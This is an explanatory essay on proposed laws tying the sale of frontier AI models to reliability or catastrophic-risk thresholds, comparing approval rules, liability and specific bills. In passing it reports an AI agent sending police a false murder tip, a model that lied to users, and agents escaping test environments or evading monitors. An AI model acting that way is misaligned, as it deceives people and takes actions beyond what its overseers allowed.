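# Rules that would let the largest AI models be sold only if they meet a reliability threshold

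## What the proposals ask for and what reliability means

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would let a company sell its largest AI models only if those models fail rarely enough. One example is a very large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and can write, answer questions, produce software and operate other programs. Under such a rule, the company could keep the model and go on improving it, but could charge for it only if it failed in fewer than, say, one in a thousand of the tasks customers gave it. The share of tasks that go wrong is the model's failure rate, and the highest failure rate at which the company may still sell the model is the reliability threshold, or pass mark.

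Several proposals would make earnings from a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) depend on how well the model behaves. They differ on nearly everything else, including who checks the model, what counts as a failure, and whether a model that fails is kept off the market or only loses money there. The writer Baldur Bjarnason comes closest to stating the shared aim outright in *How to regulate AI*, arguing that if companies rather than criminals are the main source of trouble, regulators have to "directly attack the tech industry's ability to profit from the tech". Most of the other proposals are about safety, and affect profit only because a developer earns little from a model it is not allowed to release.

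### Three routes

An approval rule forbids the sale or release of a model until someone has shown that it meets a standard. The company in the example would submit its model to a regulator or an independent evaluator (a testing body outside the company) and could start selling only if the measured failure rate was below one in a thousand. In written answers to the US Senate, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) asked for a regime like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, which would weigh risks against benefits before large-scale deployment. A framework from Sen. Blumenthal's office that year made licences conditional on testing before deployment. The clearest current example is the MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which no model can be released without approval.

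A government can also approve models without a statute. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the US government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July 2026. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, regards the episode as formalising a practice of government approval.

A power to block releases is weaker than a rule requiring approval before sale. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill, still under negotiation in September 2026, that would let the government stop a release and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. Under this bill, a model would go on sale if the government did nothing, whereas an approval rule would keep it off the market until the government approved it.

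A financial rule lets the company sell from the first day and makes it pay for what goes wrong. It can pay through court-ordered damages (liability), compulsory insurance, a levy, or a bond that it deposits in advance and forfeits after a failure. The version that gained ground in autumn 2026 is strict liability, under which a company is responsible for harm whether or not it was careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a tiger, whose owner is responsible in many jurisdictions for anyone it hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. Kahn was writing after a run of incidents with AI agents, which are models that act through software tools with little supervision. One agent at the developer Anthropic had tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

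Two bills from the same weeks rely on financial liability. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill that would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes one that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

A financial rule implies a reliability threshold even if no official sets one. If the company earns a margin m on each task and pays h on average for each failure, selling is worthwhile only while the failure rate stays below m/h. With a margin of five cents and an average payment of fifty dollars, the break-even rate is one in a thousand, the same as in the approval example. The break-even rate depends on what victims can collect. If only one failure in ten leads to that fifty-dollar payment, the average falls to five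 dollars and the break-even rate rises to one in a hundred.

Some people see that flexibility as the point. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, an online essay, gives the example of steam trains, whose sparks sometimes set fire to a farmer's crops. Banning trains would end the fires but also lose all the benefits of the railway. Liability makes the railway pay for the burned crops and lets it keep running if it can afford to.

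Rewards make reliable models more profitable but leave unreliable ones on the market. One such reward is a safe harbour, which gives legal protection, such as reduced liability, to a developer that meets a standard. Government purchasing has a similar effect. For example, a tax authority could announce that it will buy only models that fail fewer than one in a thousand of the authority's own test cases. A company whose model did worse would lose that customer but could still sell to others.

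Legislators can combine the routes. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act sets safety standards that models must meet before release and makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

### An early version from 2023

Rough versions of all three routes appear in *Large Language Models* (Kim, Andreas and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a policy brief from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It proposed standards that tighten on a schedule. Regulators would for now allow models that are not safe enough, require providers to warn users, and announce that stricter requirements will take effect in a set number of years. A later requirement might be that models attribute every factual claim they generate. The precedents come from US car regulation. A 2007 law raised fuel-economy standards step by step, and the road-safety agency announced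 its backup-camera requirement four years before it took effect.

The brief also proposes rewarding developers that voluntarily adopt features such as hard-to-remove watermarks or better guardrails. They would face less liability, fewer audits or lighter disclosure duties. Kim and colleagues compare this to agreements in which US agencies exempt landowners from certain land-use restrictions in return for protecting an endangered species. Ordinary liability law would remain as a "negative incentive", and they expect a mixture of both kinds of incentive to be useful.

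The schedule is the part worth keeping because, as the brief concedes, nobody in 2023 could give strict guarantees against unpredictable behaviour in these models. A threshold that no model can meet would amount to a ban if it applied immediately, but setting it four years ahead makes it a target. However, the brief does not set a failure rate. Its requirements are mostly features, which an inspector can check for as easily as a camera in a car, whereas nobody can tell just by looking at a model that it fails once in a thousand tasks.

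### Which models, and how good

Public debate often confuses the reliability threshold with the scope trigger, which determines which models or companies a rule covers. A model can be covered by a rule without failing the threshold. Similarly, in road law, a lorry's weight determines whether its driver needs a special licence, and the driving test determines whether the driver gets one.

Some of the confusion comes from vocabulary. Rules commonly use training compute, the amount of calculation that went into making a model, to decide which models they cover. It is counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and laws and papers call a figure such as 10^25 FLOP a "compute threshold", which sounds like a pass mark. Exceeding the threshold gives a developer extra duties but doesn't mean the model has failed a test. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested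 a very large amount of compute as an initial criterion for identifying the models to regulate. It proposed that regulators refine the criterion over time, since good data and better algorithms can also produce a leading model.

Other triggers are based on revenue, capability or company. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a US federal draft that counts a firm as a "frontier developer" only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million. The Senate draft in Stan's report would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, would define the law's scope by large developers as companies rather than by individual models or uses. None of these triggers specifies how often a covered model may fail. The revised FRONTIER Act in the US House has a trigger but, according to Hashim and colleagues, sets no binding federal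 safety standards.

The word "sold" also needs to be defined. Kim and colleagues separate models that a company uses in-house, models that it hosts for customers, and models that anyone can download. A rule against charging would cover hosted models but not free downloads or models that a company keeps for its own work. That is one reason to regulate release or use instead of payment, and the SAFE AI Act draft extends to testing before internal deployment.

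### Two meanings of reliability

In everyday speech, a reliable model gives right answers and does what people tell it to do. Engineers use a stricter definition. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) call a system reliable only if good evidence shows that it will keep doing its job for a set length of time, under operating conditions specified in advance. A failure rate of one in a thousand is therefore meaningless without a statement of what counts as a failure, which users, tasks and tools the rate covers, and what testing supports it. Under their definition, a system fails even when it reaches the right result if it does so through an unauthorised action, a breach of privacy or unsound reasoning. They count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices a gap in its reasoning and passes the question to a human.

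Most of the bills seek a low risk of catastrophe rather than reliability. The July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, sets the threshold at a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The failures that Pan and colleagues cite from ordinary use are much smaller. Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares, and a report that Deloitte prepared for the Australian government contained references to nonexistent works and an invented court quotation. A model could make mistakes like these every hour and remain far below the bill's threshold.

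The two meanings of reliability can conflict. Anderljung and colleagues count helping a non-expert design a biological weapon as a dangerous capability, and that harm occurs when the model does exactly what its user asks, so better obedience makes it worse. The meanings can also overlap. An agent that escapes its test environment and acts on real systems has failed in the ordinary sense, and a much more capable agent doing the same could cause a catastrophe. But a single failure rate can't measure both, because it counts a wrong fare and a city-wide blackout as one failure each. Liability rules can apply to both kinds of failure, because a court can award damages for small harms as well as large ones.

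### Why a capable model can still be unreliable

Two models can each score 90 per cent on a test but differ in reliability. If one gets the same tenth of the questions wrong on every attempt and the other gets a random tenth wrong each time, then after five attempts the first will have answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly every time, and the second only about 59 per cent (0.9 multiplied by itself five times). A user can learn which tasks the first model gets wrong and avoid using it for them, but the second could fail on any task. For this reason, Pan and colleagues argue that average accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, measures capability but not reliability.

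Agents are less reliable on longer jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step job without an error only about 60% of the time, assuming errors are independent and it corrects none of them.

Some of the trouble comes from deep learning, the method used to build these models, which produces systems that are hard to interpret and control. Kim and colleagues list the resulting problems: nearly identical inputs can produce quite different answers, models "hallucinate" plausible falsehoods, and users can bypass safeguards with tricks known as jailbreaks. Fluent prose hides the errors from readers who lack the expertise to check. Other failures cannot be attributed to any single component. Pan and colleagues imagine a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

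Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay on measurements that Rabanser and colleagues made in 2026, concludes that rising average scores can hide inconsistency and even catastrophic failures. It acknowledges that the measurements cover only two benchmarks, but adds that newer tests mostly support the same conclusion.

### Why the largest models, and the arguments in brief

Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for singling out frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear in them unexpectedly and go undetected, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and the models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. All three reasons concern catastrophe, and none is a reason to think that bigger models make more everyday mistakes than smaller ones. A rule against wrong fares and invented references would therefore need a different reason to cover only frontier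 models. The most likely reason is that many companies build products on the same few models, so a flaw in one model can turn up in every product built on it.

Supporters of such rules argue that the market will not produce reliability on its own. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* that customers want reliability but want capability more, pointing to o3, an OpenAI model that people kept using although it lied to them. Some of the harm from unreliable models falls on people who never bought them, so it does not appear in the developer's accounts. Anderljung and colleagues judge that industry self-regulation is unlikely to provide enough protection.

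Opponents doubt that the proposed regulatory tools would work well. *AI Regulation*, a Stanford essay, warns that licensing and auditing may be infeasible or may not fit the harm in question. Bjarnason, who wants tough rules, complains that the ones governments adopt tend to entrench the leading companies. Kahn says strict liability could curtail open-source AI. Official approval could also give developers an excuse when something goes wrong. According to Pringle (2026) in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, insisted in September 2026 that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies.

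## What the bills and policy papers would require before sale

A law that tied the sale of an AI model to its reliability would have to settle which companies it covers, what they must show, who judges the evidence, what happens to a model that fails, and who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Legislators in Washington and Sacramento have specified in detail which companies their bills would cover, but have been much vaguer about what those companies must show. Judging by the proposals' texts and sponsors' summaries, no major proposal since 2023 sets a maximum failure rate, and most of the bills would let a company start selling a model before anyone outside the company has judged it.

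### Early designs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known early proposal of this kind to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He called for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Outside experts would check that each model met stated safety thresholds and "percentages of performance" on particular questions. Altman named no percentages, but few later proposals have come as close to a numerical pass mark.

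That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley outlined a licensing law. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models if they ran programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment and reporting incidents. The outline did not specify what results the tests had to produce, so a developer could meet those conditions by testing diligently. In the summer, Anderljung and colleagues had described a similar licence for deployment, which a developer would earn by showing that it complied with a set of safety standards. Those standards still had to be written.

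Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a scheme that would require one approval before a large training run and another before deployment. Salvador identifies the difficulty of specifying what makes a model ready for deployment as one of the main obstacles to the scheme.

California's *SB 1047*, a 2024 bill, nearly put a test of this kind into law. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Developers could not release a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from events such as cyberattacks on infrastructure. Developers would judge the risk themselves, and the state's attorney general could sue those that judged badly. A new Board of Frontier Models would approve yearly updates to the definition of a covered model, but the bill gave no one the job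 of deciding how large a risk was unreasonable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a working group on frontier models, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the milder bill that followed.

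### A test that nobody can fail

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it asked for, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Those who deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. Government testers would report on how likely each model was to cause serious incidents, including loss of control.

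However, a company would comply by submitting its model for testing, and a bad report would not keep the model off the market. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, so the senators may have wanted to collect evidence first and choose a threshold later. Congress has not passed the bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced it with five co-sponsors on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

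The bill sorts developers into three tiers:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, and must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents.
- A developer that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it did. A framework is the company's own document on which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
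- Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must let outsiders judge whether its precautions are good enough.

The bill's standard for that judgement is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Precautions meet it if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This means the expected benefit must be greater than the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do.

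The bill allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, so its expected damage (p × H) is $1 billion. The model passes if its expected benefits are $5 billion and fails if they are $500 million. A fixed reliability threshold would treat the two cases alike, since the model is equally dangerous in both.

The bill sets a looser limit for models with larger expected benefits. This is defensible as economics, because keeping a very useful model off the market also does harm, but it gives the loosest limit to the developers who expect the most from their products. The bill also doesn't specify who estimates the benefits, over what period, or how to weigh dollars against deaths.

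An independent verification organisation, or IVO, makes the judgement. This is a private firm that the Commerce Department licenses and the developer hires. To get a licence, the firm submits a plan with its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, which could include a numerical threshold. One firm might propose that a model must refuse 99.9 per cent of requests for help with a pathogen, while another might rely on interviews and documents. The department could license both if it found both plans adequate. Once hired, an IVO reports at least every six months. The developer has fourteen days to describe what it will do about any weaknesses, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is enough.

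None of this has to happen before a model goes on sale. The developer must publish its own report on the model by the time of release, but it can release the model without waiting for the IVO. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, correctly criticizes the bill for never requiring anyone, in government or outside it, to decide beforehand whether a model should reach the public.

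A bad verdict from the IVO has little force by itself. The section on verification sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or misreporting its findings, but none for a bad verdict. The department could, however, write regulations on when corrections are compulsory. The Secretary of Commerce can take a model off the market only by issuing an emergency order, which requires an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully risks ten years in prison.

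A model can fail the bill's test and stay on sale. For example, an evaluator might conclude that a model's risks outweigh its benefits because it could help someone build a weapon within a few years. If that danger is not imminent, the evaluator recommends corrections and customers keep using the model.

How often the Secretary could suspend a model depends on how the bill's definitions are read. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of one of the listed disasters. Read literally, this requires the risk to be present, but the disaster can be years away. The Secretary could then suspend many very capable models, including some whose benefits outweigh their risks. A court would probably read "imminent" more narrowly, which would let the Secretary suspend far fewer models.

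### Who has to go to court

Anthropic has circulated a draft under which a judge, not the Secretary, would stop a release. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the confidential text, which Politico obtained in October. The government could block only models that might cause at least $1 billion of damage or roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay them if the payment did not affect their independence. An evaluator that found a danger on this scale would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment, and the department would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington.

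Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require the department to prove an imminent catastrophic risk and would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic's spokesperson told reporters that the draft represents the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework, which the company has promoted to federal and state lawmakers since June.

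Both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act put the burden of proof on the government, but they differ on whether a company can keep selling the model during a dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's order takes effect at once. A court can review the order only after it becomes final, and can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, a standard that favours the government. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays on sale until the judge rules. A company earning $50 million a day from a model would lose more than $2 billion in revenue during a 45-day provisional order, but would pay only legal fees during 45 days of litigation under Anthropic's draft.

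Under the Senate draft that Stan reported, a company would have to sue to undo a block. The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A duty of care is a standard of conduct, so a careful company could fulfil it and still produce a dangerous model. Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had published no text by mid-September 2026 and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts on testing.

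### Judging the model before release

Sexton's own proposal would keep every frontier model off the market unless it passed a review of whether it was safe to release. The MONITOR Act takes the same approach.

Sexton considers two possible judges. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, which could easily use classified information and would have clear authority. But government agencies can take years to decide, while new models appear every few months, and a White House could misuse the power. IVOs, the other option, would be further removed from politics but might approve models too readily because the companies they audit would pay them.

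Either arrangement would require more funding for CAISI. Its budget is $15 million a year, and Sexton wants at least $100 million. Three years of the present budget would total less than half a per cent of the $10 billion that a developer must spend to enter the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

The developer would in effect carry the burden of proof, because a model would stay off the market until the reviewer cleared it. It is less clear what the developer would have to prove. Sexton writes about filtering out models with unacceptably high risks but does not define "unacceptable", and concedes that a finding of safety is an assessment and "not a scientific fact". Partly for that reason, Sexton wants decisions to be time-limited and reversible where possible, with testing continuing after release.

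ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, comes nearer to a measurable threshold. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks in five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- hacking
- the automation of AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- models that act against their developers' intentions or escape control

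In each area, the framework would have to state the thresholds at which the developer must act, "expressed in terms of model behavior or evaluation results". A threshold such as "evades its monitor in more than one test in 10,000" would qualify. The developer would propose the figure, and the government would decide whether it was strict enough. Later revisions could change the technical methods but could not reduce the public's margin of safety.

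Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. Accredited private firms could eventually take over much of the compliance work, but they would never be allowed to decide whether the framework is adequate. The FRONTIER Act gives that decision to IVOs.

ARI would also put the burden of proof on the developer in disputes over safeguards, and on the government when it wants to extend an emergency order. If the two disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment should stop until they settle it. If the government issues an emergency order because the standards have not kept up with a danger, the order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The court should require substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent. This division is sensible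 because a developer can prepare for a published standard but not for an emergency order.

### California's bills of December 2026

California's 2025 law, SB 53, mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. On 7 December 2026, legislators introduced two bills that would go further.

AB 1 would require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The state would assign evaluators to work inside the large developers, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the company choose its evaluator. The state's Office of Emergency Services could also issue orders to contain a serious incident. The bill requires an assessment, but the sponsor's summary gives no level of risk at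 which release becomes unlawful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill, expects its technical problems to be fixable, and summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement".

The numerical limits in SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, apply to computing power. The bill would cap the share of computing that the largest developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs and that the emergency office would adjust the caps every quarter. Mowshowitz adds that it would set minimum spending on safety and security, delay the use of new models in AI research, and allow limits on how fast capabilities advance.

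Developers would report monthly on how they divide their computing between safety research and making models more capable (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The emergency office could also limit the deployment of models. Computing time is much easier to count than failures, which helps explain why this bill can use numbers and the others do not. However, a company could stay within its cap and still sell a model that failed constantly. Neither bill will make much progress before 4 January 2027, when the legislative session starts in earnest.

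The proposals differ most in who judges a model and who has to prove the case.

| Proposal | Whom it covers | What the developer must show | Who judges | What happens on failure | Who must prove the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer, then a court | Release is unlawful | The state |
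| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Models above 10^26 FLOP | That it has taken part in testing | Department of Energy | Nothing automatic | Nobody, since no pass is required |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Strictest duties above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed private evaluators | Recommended corrections, or suspension if the risk is imminent | Secretary of Commerce |
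| Senate draft (2026) | The most advanced models | Design aimed at preventing catastrophe | Still under negotiation | Government may block release | Unsettled, but the company must sue |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Frontier developers and their models | No risk of a listed catastrophe | Registered evaluators, then a judge | Judge may stop release | Commerce Department |
| Third Way (2026) | Frontier models, by training volume and capability | The model is safe to release | CAISI or licensed evaluators | No release | In effect, the developer |
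| ARI (2026) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million a year | Framework meets federal minimums | Government examiners | Penalties, or a halt | Developer in disputes, government in emergencies |
| AB 1 (2026) | Strictest duties above $100 million a year in research spending | A catastrophic-risk assessment | Developer, with state-assigned evaluators | Emergency orders after incidents | Not stated in the summary |
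| SB 27 (2026) | The five fastest-moving labs | Computing use within the caps | Independent evaluators and the state | State may limit deployment | Not stated in press accounts |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose evaluators agree that a new model's chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year is between one in a million and one in a hundred, but can't narrow the range further. Third Way's rule would probably keep the model off the market because nobody could show that it was safe, while the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft would probably leave it on sale because nobody could show that it was dangerous.

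### Covering models or covering companies

Training compute is a convenient way to decide which models a rule covers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but the amount needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. ARI calls compute "an imperfect proxy", and would have the regulator adjust the figure on a fixed cycle and eventually define frontier models by what they can do. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 sets its figure at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the amount in the federal proposals. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials can only raise the compute and spending figures. If better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a fifth of the compute, the department could not lower the compute figure to cover it.

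The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 paper argues for covering companies based on how much they spend, perhaps about $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Developers increasingly improve models by using computing power after the main training run or during use, and a count of training FLOP can miss much of that. Many of the dangers also come from what a company does across all its models, including how well it guards their weights and what it lets them do internally before release. ARI says there is already evidence that models in internal use can reach dangerous capability levels before public release. The FRONTIER Act and AB 1 both extend to internal use.

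Sponsors also like spending triggers because they spare small firms. Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Ripon Advance that tying coverage to large research budgets would let "smaller innovators" build technology instead of dealing with red tape. To stop a company from appearing smaller than it is, the bill counts the revenue and spending of all the company's affiliates, regardless of how its accountants classify the money.

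Most of these proposals combine the two triggers, but they can treat the same company differently. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spends $200 million a year on AI, all of it on training. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents. It would not need a framework or an evaluator, because it would spend $600 million over three years, which is less than the required $1 billion. ARI's blueprint would cover the company in full. The strictest parts of AB 1 would also apply, according to the sponsor's description, as long as the money counted as frontier research.

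The choice of trigger also tends to influence what regulators examine under the law. If a bill covers companies, evaluators will naturally look at how well each company manages risk, which is mostly what they would assess under the FRONTIER Act. But a failure rate describes a model doing particular work, not a company. A legislature could instead select companies by spending, which is fairly easy to verify, and then test each model they sell. That looks like the better combination for a reliability rule, though it would not answer Newsom's objection about small but dangerous models.

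For ordinary mistakes, the number of people who depend on a model matters more than compute or spending, and neither of those measures it well. A small model in a popular product could produce more wrong answers in a day than a very large one that few people use. Revenue is the closest these bills come to measuring use, and the FRONTIER Act counts it for the whole company.

### Words where a number would go

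The numbers in the proposals, such as 10^26 FLOP, $1 billion of damage, 50 casualties and 72 hours, determine who is subject to a rule, how severe a disaster has to be and how fast people must respond. A limit on risk also needs a probability, but the FRONTIER Act uses the words "foreseeable and material" instead, and SB 1047 used "unreasonable". Two honest evaluators could therefore agree that a model had a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of killing 50 people and still disagree about whether it should be sold.

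Somebody has to fill that gap, and often it would be the developer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a highly capable model. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far above the FRONTIER Act's level of 50 people or $1 billion, so an accident that the bill treats as a catastrophe could fall outside the harm the company plans for. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. ARI objects to self-regulation for this reason, since developers can revise their commitments at will. (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each also published a blueprint for federal legislation, as ARI notes.)

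A figure that Congress wrote into law in 2026 might be outdated by 2028. ARI's regulator, which would revise its standards on a schedule, is a better solution to this problem than replacing the figure with a word like "reasonable" and leaving the courts to interpret it. There is a fair case for using words, since courts have long applied "reasonable" to careless drivers and doctors without a numerical definition. But they could do so because they had thousands of crashes and botched operations to compare, and AI catastrophes would, with luck, be too rare to provide enough cases.

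Even with an agreed probability, a rule would have to specify whether the limit applies, for example, per model or per year. Neither version would limit the total risk from the industry. If five companies each released four models a year, and each model had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe from a year's releases would be about 2 per cent. The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks applies to one model at a time, so all twenty could pass.

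The main bills do not cover everyday mistakes, so a developer would be accountable for them only to its customers and, where liability law applied, to the courts.

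## Whether such rules would make developers build more reliable models

A developer pays for all the testing and engineering that prevents failures but often bears only part of the harm from them, so it has reason to spend too little on prevention. Financial rules and approval rules are two ways to correct this. Economists have compared such methods for half a century, mostly for pollution and accidents. Their results suggest using liability for failures that are large enough to sue over and small enough for the developer to pay for, and requiring approval to prevent catastrophes. The results also suggest that a badly placed rule could make products less safe.

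### The developer's share of the harm

Suppose an airline pays a developer $0.10 for each passenger question the developer's model answers. Each answer costs the developer $0.04 to produce, and each wrong answer does $5 of harm, mostly to the passenger. If the developer has to pay for all of that harm, it breaks even when 1.2 per cent of answers are wrong (the $0.06 margin divided by $5). If it has to pay for only a tenth, it breaks even at 12 per cent, when the average answer does $0.60 of harm, ten times the developer's margin.

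A law that made the developer pay for all the harm would therefore cut the implied threshold from 12 to 1.2 per cent. The threshold would also depend on the model's use. If the model advised patients on medicines and a wrong answer did $500 of harm on average, the break-even error rate would be 0.012 per cent. If airlines were willing to pay 15 cents for an answer, the rate for passengers' questions would rise to 2.2 per cent. An official writing an approval rule would have to work out a figure for each use.

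Making developers pay for harm also affects how much they spend on improving a model that is already good enough to sell. Suppose the airline's model gets 1 per cent of answers wrong, and an automatic check costing one cent per answer would halve that. The check would prevent 2.5 cents of harm per answer. A developer that pays for all the harm would buy it, because its profit per answer would rise from 1 cent to 2.5 cents. If the developer paid for only a tenth of the harm, the check would save it a quarter of a cent per answer, which is less than the check costs, so it wouldn't buy it. An approval rule with a pass mark of 1 per cent wouldn't make it do so, since the model already passes.

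In *Liability for Accidents*, the legal economist Shavell (2008) gives a general model of how liability affects spending on care. Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident does. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)h. A company that must pay for all the harm bears this same total cost, so it chooses the same x. A company that pays for only a tenth of the harm minimises x + p(x)h/10, so it spends less on care.

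### What customers already punish

One objection is that such rules are unnecessary when the buyer suffers the harm and knows the failure rate, because the price then adjusts without any law. A buyer who expects to lose five cents per answer to errors will pay five cents less per answer than for a perfect model, so the developer loses the same amount as if a court had ordered it to pay for the errors.

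*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) collects cases in which buyers reacted strongly. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 per cent in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90 per cent after an outbreak of E. coli. Audi's sales fell by 69 per cent after reports that its cars accelerated without warning, although there may have been no mechanical fault. The Audi case also shows that customers punish companies for the failures they believe happened, which may differ from the actual ones.

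They argue that market pressure is strongest for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch them closely and their makers have more to lose. Researchers had studied several such products, and liability had not measurably improved the safety of any of them. For every dollar that reached a victim, the two sides together spent more than a dollar on legal costs. Popular AI models are very widely sold, so this is good evidence against relying on lawsuits to reduce everyday mistakes that hurt paying customers.

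The argument is weaker when customers can't see the failures. Polinsky and Shavell accept that market pressure weakens when harms are small, infrequent, slow to appear, hard to trace or concealed. Many of a language model's mistakes fit that description, since a user who could easily spot a false answer might not have needed to ask. Rare failures are also hard to count. Someone who gives a model 1,000 tasks a year would expect one failure at a failure rate of one in 1,000, and most likely none at one in 5,000, too small a difference to guide a purchase. A bank running a million tasks a month would expect 1,000 failures at the first rate and 200 at the second, and could demand a discount or change supplier. Market pressure should therefore work much better for large businesses that check their results than for individuals.

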